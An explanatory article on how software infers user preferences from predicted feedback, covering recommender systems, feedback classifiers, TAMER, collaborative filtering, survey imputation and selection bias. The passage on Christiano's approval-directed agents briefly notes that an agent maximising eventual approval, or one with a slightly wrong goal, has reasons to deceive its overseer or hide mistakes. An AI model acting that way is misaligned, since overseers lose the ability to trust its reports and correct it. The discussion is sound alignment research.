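# Inferring What Users Want from Predicted Feedback Instead of Asking Them

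## What does it mean to infer a preference from predicted feedback?

Software that acts on someone's behalf needs some idea of what that person wants. It can ask, or it can learn from the person's reactions to its earlier work, predict which next action would get a good reaction, and take that action. Recommender systems, which choose the films or products a website shows each user, have relied on recorded reactions since the 1990s. Researchers now apply the same idea to chatbots, writing tools and household assistants.

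Suppose an assistant drafts emails for a user who has never said how long or formal they should be. A client asks whether Thursday's meeting can move. The assistant could ask the user whether she wants two friendly lines or a formal letter. Or it could check the forty drafts it has already written for her, find that she sent the short ones unchanged and shortened the long ones, and write two lines.

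A user's *preference* is what she would choose or value among the drafts the assistant could write. *Feedback* is any reaction to a draft. It is explicit when she gives a judgement, such as a thumbs-down or the remark "too stiff", and implicit when the assistant has to infer it from what she does with the draft, such as sending it untouched, trimming it or deleting it. A *feedback model* estimates how likely a given draft is to get a positive reaction in a given context. Inferring her preference from predicted feedback means using that estimate as a guide to what she wants.

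*Elicitation* means learning the preference by asking her questions or offering her choices. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier) describes the aim of automated elicitation as learning enough about a person to make a good decision, which is much less than learning everything. Each question places a *burden* on her, meaning that it takes time and mental effort and interrupts her. On the assistant's first day, the forty drafts don't exist yet, and engineers call this lack of history a *cold start*.

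A person's preferences usually depend on context. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, point out that the same person may want an informal tone with family and a formal one with a colleague, and may be unaware of some of her own preferences or fail to include them in a request. In their experiment, a language model played the user and edited emails according to a hidden list of preferences, which called for short, conversational messages with no closing on personal matters and structured, respectful ones in reports to superiors. The assistant saw only the edits. With a real person, there is no such list to check the assistant's guesses against, which causes most of the difficulties discussed below.

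### Feedback, predicted feedback and preference

*UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026), a method for adapting chatbots to individual users, defines the preference as $R_u(y, x)$, the satisfaction that user $u$ takes in response $y$ to request $x$. This satisfaction exists in the user's judgement, and neither the model nor any outside algorithm can observe it. The email assistant can observe feedback, where $F = 1$ if the user reacts well to a draft and $F = 0$ if she does not. The feedback model estimates the probability that $F = 1$, written $\hat{p}(y, x)$. An assistant acting on predicted feedback picks the draft with the highest $\hat{p}$, which can easily differ from the draft that suits the user best, the one with the highest $R_u$.

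Suppose a user has seven emails to answer before her train. The assistant drafts a long, stiff reply and she sends it, so the feedback is positive even though the draft was poor. Serramia, Criado and Luck (2023), in *Collaborative filtering to capture AI user's preferences as norms*, describe a similar problem with permission requests. Someone asks a voice assistant about the weather, the weather app first requests access to their contacts, and the person, tired or in a rush, agrees to something they would rather refuse.

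Or suppose she reads a draft, finds it exactly right, and phones the client instead of sending it. The log now contains an unsent draft, as it would if the draft had been bad. Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, faced this problem when building a television recommender from viewing records alone. A viewer who has not watched a show may dislike it, may never have heard of it, or may have been out. Watching is ambiguous too, since the viewer might be asleep. For each viewer and show, they kept a guess at the preference, set to 1 if the person had watched any of the show and 0 otherwise. They also kept a weight for how much to trust that guess, $c = 1 + \alpha r$, where $r$ is the number of times the person watched the show through. With $\alpha = 40$, a value that worked well for them, one complete viewing gets 41 times as much weight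 as no viewing.

So silence is still evidence, though weak. *NIFTY*, the writing system in *Enhancing AI Assisted Writing with One-Shot Implicit Negative Feedback* (2024), infers what a user means to say from the suggested replies they passed over. It produced the intended kind of message up to 89% more often than a system without that signal. This result came from tests with a simulated user who clicks on a suggestion when it matches the intended message. Real people might also skip a reply because it is too formal, or because they would rather write their own.

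The model can also predict the feedback itself incorrectly. The user's forty emails were all about scheduling, but now she is writing to a colleague whose father has died. The model estimates a 90% chance that she will accept a two-line note, and she deletes it and writes a page. This kind of mistake can at least be detected, because the system records the deletion and can use it in the next estimate.

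Prediction errors don't reveal a gap between feedback and preference. If a user sends long drafts unread on eight out of ten busy afternoons, a good model will predict a 0.8 chance of acceptance, and she will keep sending about 80% of them on later busy afternoons. The model predicts her behaviour accurately but is still wrong about the length she likes. More data from busy afternoons would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

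Any step from reactions to preferences therefore needs an assumption about how the two are related. Wang and colleagues state theirs openly. When a user's message asks for a change ("make it shorter", say), the response after it should on average satisfy the user more than the response before it:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_u(\text{after}) - R_u(\text{before}) \mid \text{the message asks for a change}] > 0.$$

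The assumption may fail in individual cases, since the model can misread the request or the user can change her mind. It was tested on 40 simulated users with another language model as the judge, so it remains open how well it holds for people. It seems safer for revision requests than for acceptances, because people seldom make the effort to ask for a revision without a reason, whereas pressing "send" takes no effort.

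Sometimes the assumption has to come from asking people. In *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, Hui and Boutilier (2008) studied a PowerPoint toolbar that suggests text styles after observing what the user does. They argued that even a system that only observes users needs information about the range of preferences people have and how each would affect behaviour. They proposed getting this information by questioning people beforehand, outside normal use of the program.

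There may also be no settled preference to find. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, note that people who do not know the options well often lack fully formed preferences, and that using the system helps shape the preferences they develop. Someone who has never had an assistant write her emails may not know whether she likes emails without a greeting until she has sent a few.

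### What a question adds and what it costs

Questions can reveal facts that past behaviour does not. The client may be an old school friend, or the user may have a new manager who reads nothing longer than a paragraph. Neither fact appears in the user's accepted scheduling emails, however many there are, but one short question could uncover both. Questions also burden the user, and Boutilier and colleagues break this burden down into mental effort, a sense of intrusion and the wait for a result. A prediction from existing records requires nothing from the user, but it can be wrong without anyone noticing, as when the client finds the email slightly cold and never mentions it.

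Two predictions of the same likelihood can deserve different degrees of trust. An estimate of 0.8 may be based on forty of the user's own emails or on the habits of strangers, and An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, argue that an assistant should behave differently in the two cases. A home assistant that has often seen a person dim the lights in the same circumstances could dim them itself, but one meeting the situation for the first time should only suggest it. The paper also proposes that assistants distinguish ignorance, which a question can resolve, from real variability in what the person likes, where further questions are a nuisance, and that users be able to set an "asking budget". It offers no experiment to support these proposals. The distinction matters most at a cold start, when nearly everything the assistant predicts is based on other people. *After Talking with 1,000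 Personas* (2026) uses simulated people for this stage, first training a personal assistant on users played by language models and then adjusting it to its owner from light feedback on the device.

A user's answer to a question is evidence of their preference, not the preference itself. People give bad answers when they are tired, when a system asks too often, or when they misjudge themselves. Serramia and colleagues cite a finding that people ignore cookie banners 70% of the time and click on them for privacy reasons only 10% of the time. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that people ranked urgency as their main reason for wanting an AI draft, though it hardly influenced their choices.

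There is also no sharp line between asking and predicting. A thumbs-up button under a draft is a small question that the user may ignore, and Boutilier and colleagues count requests for ratings as elicitation, along with questions like "which of these do you prefer?" They also treat exploration, in which a recommender shows someone an item other than its best guess to learn from the reaction, as an indirect way of getting people to reveal preferences. The email assistant could explore by writing one unusually curt draft. The user would then have to read and fix the draft, even though the assistant had asked her nothing. Prediction requires no extra effort from the user only when it relies on reactions she would have produced anyway.

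### Where the methods come from

In 1992, researchers at Xerox PARC built Tapestry, an email filter that was one of the earliest recommender systems. According to *A Survey Paper on Recommender Systems* (2010), its users marked messages "good" or "bad" and shared the marks, but had to write complicated queries to sort their own mail. GroupLens, two years later, removed the need for queries. It found readers whose past ratings resembled the user's and recommended the news articles those readers had rated highly. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, describe the task as filling in a table with a row for each user, a column for each item, and most of the ratings missing. Later research mostly replaced ratings with records of what people viewed or bought. A table of purchases usually has a 1 where someone bought the item and is blank elsewhere, and Castells and Jannach point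 out that a purchase does not show that the buyer liked the item.

Decision-support research began with interviewing users. A program that advises on a medical choice needs information about how much the patient minds each possible outcome, and Chajewska and colleagues (1998), in *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem*, called the full procedure for collecting it "long and tedious". Working on prenatal diagnosis, they sorted earlier patients' answers into clusters and asked each new patient only enough questions to identify her cluster, which combined asking her with predicting from other people's answers. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, observed that a program can usually find the best decision without complete information about a person's preferences, and can skip any question whose burden outweighs its benefit to the decision.

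Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, extended acting on predicted approval to agents of any ability. His December 2014 essay, also available on the explanatory site Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, describes a human overseer, Hugh, and an artificial agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Hugh rarely gives an actual rating, so he can oversee many agents at once, and Arthur can estimate how he would rate an action after hours of work with computers and assistants, even if he would really give the decision only a few seconds.

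Christiano contrasted approval-directed agents with goal-directed ones, which choose actions for the outcomes they expect. At chess, an approval-directed Arthur plays moves that look good to Hugh and passes over better moves that Hugh cannot appreciate. But Christiano expected its failures to be mild. If Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur does mediocre work and someone notices, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake.

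The email assistant's feedback model predicts what the user will do with a draft in the next few seconds, which is much easier to collect data on than her considered judgement. Given an hour to think, she would probably have marked down the stiff letter she sent on her way to the train. But considered judgements also need a sensible rating scale. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses. Hugh should mark down the risk itself, or penalise a wrong crossing far more heavily than needless caution. A log of accepted and rejected drafts has the same flaw as Hugh's ratings, because it treats an email that loses the client the same as one that is merely clumsy.

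Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, rejects the training methods Christiano later built around the proposal but thinks its underlying intuition may be sound. An agent that maximises the approval it eventually receives has a reason to deceive Hugh, but one that checks each plan with Hugh as he is now would find that he disapproves of being deceived. Byrnes takes two difficulties from the researcher Abram Demski. First, no human can inspect billions of plans, so a learned model has to stand in for Hugh, and its judgments may differ from his. Second, the model is limited to roughly what Hugh knows and cannot judge a plan in terms he would not understand.

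Christiano proposed having Arthur ask Hugh questions to guard against misjudging him. When the stakes are high, he wrote, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him even if Arthur already knows the answer, so that Arthur will also ask when it mistakenly thinks it knows.

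## How does a system learn to predict feedback?

A feedback model learns from a log of past cases. For the email assistant, each row of the log holds a context (the sender, subject and time of day), an action (the draft the assistant offered) and the user's reaction. The designers then decide which reactions count as positive. Suppose they label a draft 1 if the user sent it unchanged and 0 if she edited or deleted it. This rule gives a 0 to a draft in which she fixed one comma and a 1 to a draft she sent without reading. Because the model learns to predict these labels, later steps can't correct a careless rule.

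The next step is to fit a classifier, a program that takes in the context $x$, the draft $y$ and the user $u$ and puts out an estimate $\hat{p}$ of $P(F = 1 \mid x, y, u)$, the probability of a positive reaction. Fitting means adjusting the classifier's internal weights until its estimates match the $N$ labelled rows as closely as possible. The usual measure of mismatch is the *binary cross-entropy loss*:

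$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[F_i \log \hat{p}_i + (1 - F_i)\log(1 - \hat{p}_i)\right].$$

Because $F_i$ is either 1 or 0, only one of the two terms is nonzero in each row. If the user sent the draft, the penalty is $-\log \hat{p}$ (with natural logarithms), which is 0.11 if the model predicted a 90% chance that she would send it and 2.3 if it predicted 10%. If she deleted the draft, the penalty is 2.3 for the 90% prediction and 0.11 for the 10% prediction. The penalty for a confident wrong prediction is therefore about twenty times the penalty for an equally confident correct one.

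This loss also favours accurate probabilities. Suppose the log contains ten nearly identical drafts, of which she sent eight. A model that gives all ten the same estimate $q$ has an average penalty of $-0.8\log q - 0.2\log(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q = 0.8$. An estimate of 0.95 would raise the average penalty from 0.50 to 0.64. With enough data, designers can therefore read the output as a probability, meaning that she should send about 80% of the drafts scored 0.8.

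The finished model can score drafts that nobody has reacted to yet. The assistant might write five candidates and show the one with the highest score, or list all five in order. It might show nothing when even the best candidate scores too low to be worth the user's attention. Developers can also use the score as the reward when they train the model that writes the drafts, as Meta did with predicted "love" reactions for a chatbot.

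*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback model for music streaming, trained on a public log of five billion interactions between listeners and tracks. The model takes a listener's history as input, in the form of an alternating sequence of tracks and reactions. For the next recommended track, it estimates the chance of a like and the fraction of the track the listener will play. It learns both estimates with a cross-entropy loss, which also works when the label is a fraction such as 0.7.

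Matveev and colleagues tested the model on the last week of the log, which they had kept out of training. Likes are hard to predict because listeners give them to only 1.13% of tracks. The researchers measured the share of the model's predicted likes that were real, averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs. Random guessing scores about 0.011 and a perfect model scores 1. The feedback model scored 0.243, about 21 times the score for random guessing, but on average most of its predicted likes were still wrong.

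They also report that its estimate of the total reward, which is one point for a like plus up to a tenth of a point for listening, was off by only 0.034 on average. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because likes are so rare that a model with the same listening estimates that never predicted a like would be off by at most about 0.029.

The recommender can also use the feedback model to choose what to play. It generates several possible sequences of eight tracks, the feedback model predicts the listener's reaction to each track, and the system plays the first track of the sequence with the highest predicted total. Generating more sequences raised the predicted total. But the same model both picked and scored the sequences, and Matveev and colleagues, who ran no live test, acknowledge that this does not show that real listeners would be better off.

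### TAMER: learning from key presses

Researchers who train robots and game-playing agents had a complete version of this method by 2009. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A person watches an agent attempt a task and presses one key to reward it and another to punish it. The agent is not given the game's score. It learns to predict the key presses and takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

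A key press gives the agent a number, so TAMER uses regression, which predicts quantities, where the email assistant used a classifier. The agent describes each action $a$ in situation $s$ by a list of features $\phi(s,a)$. In Tetris, for instance, these features capture how the board changes when a piece lands. The predicted human reward is a weighted sum of the features, $\hat{H}(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$. When the trainer gives a reward $h$, the agent adjusts its weights:

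$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big(h - \hat{H}(s,a)\big)\,\phi(s,a),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. If the agent predicted 0.2 for a move and the trainer gave it 1, the error is 0.8, and the update raises the prediction for that move and for similar moves on boards the agent has never seen. If the trainer presses nothing, the agent changes nothing, since the trainer may have looked away or may have quit because the agent already plays well enough.

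In Tetris the agent makes less than one move per second, so a trainer can react to each move separately. In Mountain Car, Knox and Stone's other task, a car has to rock back and forth between two steep hills until it has enough momentum to reach the top. The agent acts about every 0.15 seconds, so by the time the trainer presses a key, the agent has already taken another action. It then has to work out which action the trainer was responding to, a problem known as *credit assignment*.

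Knox and Stone's solution was to describe the trainer's reaction time by a probability density $g$. Each recent action then gets credit equal to the probability that the trainer was reacting to it. For an action that began $t_i$ seconds before the key press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it, the credit is

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} g(z)\,dz.$$

For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If the trainer presses the key just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, because people can't react in under 0.2 seconds. The action before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. The agent blends the features of these actions in the same proportions and uses the blend to update its weights. The method assumes the trainer had a single action in mind. Knox and Stone expected this to be wrong at times, but they thought it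 would do little harm because the credit is spread over neighbouring actions.

The agent computes $\hat{H}(s,a)$ for every available action and takes the action with the highest value. It does not consider what the action might lead to later. This is unusual in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards. Most agents have to plan for future reward because a game, for example, may give a reward only at the end. A summary of TAMER from the University of Texas at Austin explains that the agent can skip this planning because an attentive trainer has already thought about where a move leads, so her reaction can stand as a complete judgement of the move's long-term value.

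The agent doesn't need to experiment at random either. If it keeps making a bad move, the trainer keeps punishing it until the move's predicted reward falls below another move's, and the agent then tries that other move. This doesn't work for finding good moves that the trainer has never thought of.

Nine people trained agents to play Tetris. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game. In Knox and Stone's comparison, the fastest learner without a human trainer cleared 5 lines per game by then and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Slower programs eventually did far better than all of these. A genetic algorithm learned nothing in its first 500 games but cleared 586,103 lines per game after 3,000. Most of the human trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further.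 Knox and Stone had expected such a limit because the agent learns only from the trainer's judgement, and Christiano's Arthur has the same limit at chess.

### Rare reactions and inflated scores

A TAMER agent plays well as long as its predictions rank the actions correctly. If every prediction were double what it should be, the agent would choose the same moves. Other uses of a feedback model need the predicted probability itself to be accurate, and a common training trick distorts it.

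Suppose the email assistant has a thumbs-up button and users press it on 1% of drafts. A model that always predicts "no thumbs-up" is right 99% of the time but useless. Training on the full log is also slow, because almost every row is a draft that got no thumbs-up. Designers therefore often oversample the positives by repeating them, or discard some of the negatives, until positives make up, say, 10% of the training data.

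Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020), in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, compared the two approaches on a large commercial recommender by predicting which users would answer a satisfaction survey. Only about 2% did. Training on equal numbers of answered and ignored surveys was much faster than training on the full data, and the resulting model was better at distinguishing answered surveys from ignored ones.

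A model trained this way gives scores that are too high, because it has learned from a world in which positive reactions are ten times as common as they really are. Designers can correct this using odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a positive reaction to a particular draft are the overall odds of a positive reaction multiplied by a factor for how much the draft's features favour one. Resampling changes the overall odds and leaves that factor alone. So if $\pi$ is the true rate of positives and $\pi'$ the rate in the training data, the corrected probability $p$ satisfies

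$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi'/(1-\pi')}.$$

In the thumbs-up example, the true odds are 1 to 99 and the training odds are 1 to 9, so the correction multiplies the odds by $\frac{1/99}{1/9} = \frac{1}{11}$. A raw score of 0.5 means odds of 1, which the correction reduces to 1/11, a probability of 1/12 or about 8%. A raw score of 0.9 becomes 45%. A raw score of 0.1, the thumbs-up rate in the training data, becomes 1%, the true rate.

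The correction keeps the drafts in the same order, so it makes no difference to an assistant that always shows the top one. It matters if the assistant should interrupt the user only when a draft has at least a 30% chance of a thumbs-up. A draft with a raw score of 0.5 would pass that threshold, though its real chance is 8%. The formula also assumes that the designers sampled at random among the positives and among the negatives. If they kept only the thumbs-up of their most active users, the features would be skewed, and rescaling the odds would not fix that.

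### Filling the gaps with other people's reactions

A new user may have reacted to only six drafts, too few to fit a model to. *Collaborative filtering*, the method GroupLens used for news articles, can supplement this user's reactions with those of similar people. In a 2021 post on its recommendation system, YouTube gives the example of a viewer who likes tennis videos. If other people who like the same ones also enjoy jazz, YouTube may recommend jazz to this viewer, who has never watched any.

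Serramia and colleagues proposed using this method to decide what an AI system may do, so that it doesn't have to keep asking the user. The system would turn its predictions into *norms*, rules that permit or prohibit an action, such as sharing voice recordings with an app's developers. It would still ask in sensitive situations, and could use its prediction to word the question ("You'd probably rather not share this. Is that right?"). It would also repeat its predictions from time to time to detect possible changes in the user's preferences.

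*Predicting Privacy Preferences for Smart Devices as Norms* (Serramia, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) works out the details of this method and tests it. Each preference is a number from −1 (total disapproval) to 1 (total approval), and unknown preferences are left blank. The system measures how far apart two people are by adding up the differences between their answers to the questions both have answered. It then predicts a user's missing answer by averaging the answers of the closest people who have answered that question.

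Three people own smart speakers. Ana refuses to share data with the manufacturer and has never said whether she would share it with app developers. Ben refuses to share with either, and Carla shares with both. Ana's answer about the manufacturer matches Ben's, so the system predicts that she would refuse the developers too.

The system turns strongly negative predictions into prohibitions and strongly positive ones into permissions. For predictions in between, it makes no rule and uses another method, such as asking for consent. Serramia and colleagues also suggest requiring a stronger prediction to create a rule when the system has less confidence in the prediction. In their example, a prediction made with full confidence has to reach −2/3 to prohibit something but only 1/3 to permit it. For private data this seems backwards, since wrongly sharing someone's health records does more harm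 than wrongly withholding them.

The researchers tested the method on a survey in which 1,737 people had rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it would be for a voice assistant to share various kinds of data in various circumstances. They hid some of the answers from 347 of these people and predicted them from the answers of the other 1,390. Over 12,007 predictions, the average error was 0.60 points, compared with 1.04 for using the average answer of all participants and 1.61 for random guessing. For the 100 people whose answers varied most, who should be the hardest to predict, the error rose to 0.75, still well below the 1.29 from using average answers.

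So a system can learn something about a person from similar people that it can't learn from the average. But the system had about 71 answers from each person before it predicted the rest. A new owner of a smart speaker has given none, and the test doesn't show how quickly predictions worsen with fewer answers. It also compared predictions with survey answers, which may differ from what people would want when a real app asks for their contacts.

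The confidence measure did fairly well at flagging bad predictions, with a correlation of −0.67 between confidence and error. Nearly all of this came from how much the similar people agreed with one another, and almost none from how closely they resembled the user.

Serramia and colleagues then tested the norms on 47 new participants. Each answered 32 questions and rated six rules, three predicted by the system and three chosen at random. People rated the predicted rules as more appropriate, but the improvement closed only 24% of the gap between the random rules and a perfect rating. The system had skipped any question for which its prediction was unclear, so this result covers only its clearer predictions. The researchers point out that even a person's true preferences would be unlikely to get a perfect score, so some of the shortfall probably comes from the ratings themselves.

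The survey assigned its questions at random, which avoided a bias found in most real logs, where people usually choose what to react to. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012) describes how this bias affects film ratings. People mostly watch films they expect to like and rate the films they watch, so the ratings may be too high overall. Comparing predictions with other ratings from the same website won't reveal the bias, because those ratings share it. The researchers instead used ratings of randomly chosen songs, and found that predictions improved when the model accounted for why ratings were missing.

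### Asking a few people and predicting the rest

More data from similar people doesn't help if the label measures the wrong thing. The email user who sends long drafts unread on busy afternoons may resemble thousands of others who do the same, so their data would have the same problem. *Survey imputation* changes the label. A company asks a small sample of users how satisfied they were, trains a model on their answers, and uses it to estimate what everyone else would have said. The training works as before, except that $F = 1$ now means the user said she was satisfied.

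YouTube tried clicks and watch time as labels before it turned to survey ratings. By its own account, it learned in 2011 that clicks were misleading. Someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match might click on several videos that promised footage but showed a fan talking in a bedroom. In 2012 it added watch time, and views immediately fell by 20%. But people also spend time on videos they later regret, so YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives four or five. Since few viewers answer, it trained a model to predict everyone else's ratings, and it holds back some real answers to check the predictions. In its post, YouTube doesn't report how accurate they are.

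In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, Google researchers Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025) give more detail about a similar system on a recommendation platform they do not name. In more than two million survey answers, people who had finished the same proportion of an item often rated it very differently. The researchers added a satisfaction model to the recommender, so that this model could use what the recommender had learned about users and items from much more plentiful behavioural data. Time spent on an item predicted satisfaction less well than the identity of the item, and the best predictions combined both with the user's history.

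Most people who responded gave four or five stars, so the researchers counted each dissatisfied answer several times in training and corrected the scores afterwards. Weights of three and five worked best. With a weight of three, the correction multiplies the odds of satisfaction by three, so a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.75.

The researchers then used the predictions to train the recommender, whose reward had previously come from engagement alone. They multiplied that reward by the predicted probability of satisfaction, and set the reward to zero if the probability was below 0.75. Without this cut-off, the recommender reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement.

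In a live test of more than a month, five-star answers rose by 0.48%, one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89%, and people dismissed 3.03% fewer recommendations. These effects are small, but the drop in dismissals is fairly good evidence that the model had learned something real, because it was not trained on dismissals. The main measure of success is less convincing, since it relied on a separate model's predictions of satisfaction.

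Survey imputation depends heavily on who answers. In the 2020 study, Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues found that people were more likely to respond when they were more satisfied, so a model trained on those answers will overestimate how satisfied users are. To compensate, the researchers also trained the model to predict the chance that a given user would answer a given survey, and weighted each answer by one divided by that chance.

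Suppose a company surveys 1,000 regular users and 1,000 occasional ones. Of the regular users, 4% answer, and 36 of those 40 are satisfied. Of the occasional users, 1% answer, and 5 of those 10 are satisfied. Overall, 41 of the 50 answers are positive, or 82%. If each regular user's answer instead counts 25 times and each occasional user's counts 100 times, to represent everyone surveyed, the result is 1,400 out of 2,000, or 70%. This is the right figure if the people who answered are typical of their groups.

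That condition may not hold. If disappointed occasional users are less likely to answer than contented ones, the weights can't correct for it, because the model gives similar users the same chance of answering. Still, the method reduced errors for the people least likely to respond, and in live tests it reduced unsatisfying experiences, most of all among those people. Other companies have also received too few answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a question under each video, "Are you satisfied with this video?", which fewer than 2% of viewers clicked on. *USM* (2024), another system for video surveys, also uses a separate model to predict who will respond, and relies heavily on how often each person has responded before.

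Platforms have some commercial reason to keep modeling survey answers. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) says several platforms reported that at least one of their models of survey answers correlated with whether users kept coming back over the long term. Some of their other surveys showed no such link, and the review identifies no clear public evidence either way. People may also return to a service out of habit, so even a strong correlation would be weak evidence of satisfaction.

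AI assistants can use the same approach. *Large Scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents* describes how Amazon researchers combined user feedback with human annotators' judgements to infer how satisfied people were with Alexa. The more recent *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how accurate such predictions are. Its dataset contains 6,589 searches in which people gave the AI-written summary above the search results a rating from 1 to 5.

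It is hard to tell from people's behaviour whether a search summary satisfied them. When someone spends more than 30 seconds on a web page, search engines usually take it as a good sign for the page. For the summary above it, the same visit could mean that the summary left out what the person needed, or that it made them curious to read more. Wang, Shi and colleagues trained a language model to use the search and the text of the page to classify each piece of behaviour as a sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, and then predict the rating.

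On searches it had not seen, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the real ratings, compared with 0.37 for the best method that ignored behaviour and about 0.41 for older methods that treated behaviour as plain numbers. Reading behaviour in context therefore helps, but the model's predictions still account for only about a fifth of the variation in people's ratings, and their average error was 1.08 points on a five-point scale. A company comparing two versions of its summaries over millions of searches could tolerate errors of that size if they were too high as often as too low. An assistant judging whether one person liked one answer would often be wrong.

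## How are one person's preferences worked out from past reactions?

A feedback model's estimates are least reliable for drafts unlike any in the user's log. A description of her preference, such as "she likes short emails", also applies to kinds of email the assistant has never written for her. She can also read and correct it.

To get from reactions to a preference, an assistant can treat the preference as a hidden fact and keep a probability for each candidate. After each reaction, it raises the probability of the candidates that made the reaction likely and lowers the others. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. If $\theta$ is a candidate preference, $y$ a draft and $F$ the user's reaction to it, then

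$$P(\theta \mid F, y) = \frac{P(F \mid \theta, y)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(F \mid \theta', y)\,P(\theta')}.$$

$P(\theta)$ is the probability before the reaction, and the *likelihood* $P(F \mid \theta, y)$ is the chance that someone with preference $\theta$ would react this way. The sum runs over all the candidates, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the email assistant considers only two possibilities, that the user prefers short drafts or that she prefers long ones, and starts by treating them as equally likely. She gives a thumbs-up to 10% of drafts that fit her preference and 2% of drafts that don't. She then gives a short draft a thumbs-up. This is five times as likely if she prefers short drafts, so the odds that she does rise from 1:1 to 5:1, a probability of 83%.

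Next the assistant shows her a long draft, and she doesn't react. The probability of no reaction is 98% if she prefers short drafts and 90% if she prefers long ones. The odds that she prefers short drafts therefore go up by a factor of only 0.98/0.90, or 1.09, which raises the probability to about 84%.

A careless designer might record that silence as a rejection. Suppose the assistant assumes she would reject a long draft with probability 0.8 if she prefers short ones and 0.2 if she prefers long ones. The odds that she prefers short drafts then rise fourfold to 20:1, a probability of about 95%. It would take about sixteen silent long drafts to justify that much confidence.

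The mistake also compounds. If the assistant starts again from 50:50 and gets no reaction to ten long drafts in a row, it should be 70% sure that she prefers short ones. If it reads them as ten rejections, it will put the odds that she does at more than a million to one. Yet a user who loves long drafts would give no thumbs-up to ten in a row about 35% of the time.

Even the correct calculation treats each silence as separate evidence. If she never uses the button, she will be silent whichever drafts she prefers, so no number of unanswered drafts should change the estimate of her preferences. The assistant therefore has to estimate how readily she reacts as well as what she likes.

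### Silence and the people who react

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, build this distinction into their method. Their example is a user who copies text from a chatbot's response. She copies it only if she likes the response ($Y^* = 1$) and is inclined to act on it ($T = 1$), so the log records the product $Y = Y^* \cdot T$. If there is no copy, she may have disliked the response, or she may have liked it and left it where it was. Let $p$ be the chance that she likes a response of this kind, and $t$ the chance that she copies one she likes. Then the chance that she liked a response she did not copy is

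$$P(Y^* = 1 \mid Y = 0) = \frac{p(1-t)}{1 - pt}.$$

Suppose $p$ is 70% and satisfied users copy 60% of factual answers. If she doesn't copy one, the chance that she liked it falls to 48%. In casual conversation, where satisfied users copy perhaps 5% of responses, the chance falls only to 69%.

Wang, Yang and colleagues train one model to estimate $p$ and another to estimate $t$. They prove that the result is unbiased if the models' probabilities for the hidden cases are correct. This is a strong assumption because a copying rate of 42% fits $p = 0.7$ and $t = 0.6$ as well as it fits $p = 0.6$ and $t = 0.7$. The researchers tested the method on datasets of explicit ratings and simulated the silence, so the tests do not show whether it can recover the habits of real users.

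People who react also differ from people who don't. Satisfied users were more likely to answer the recommender surveys described earlier, but dissatisfied users seem more likely to click the thumbs buttons on chatbots. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed language model whose quality was 34% according to user feedback, but 83% according to a corrected estimate. If 83 of every 100 users are satisfied and dissatisfied users are nine and a half times as likely to click, about 34% of the clicks will be positive. Because the bias can run in either direction, a correction that works for surveys could make estimates from thumbs buttons less accurate.

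### Complaints and praise in chat logs

Many people react to a chatbot's response in their next message, for example with "no, shorter" or "that's not what I asked". In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT models, and used a language model to sort them. About 82% expressed no opinion of the previous response, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Users who get a good answer usually move on to their next question.

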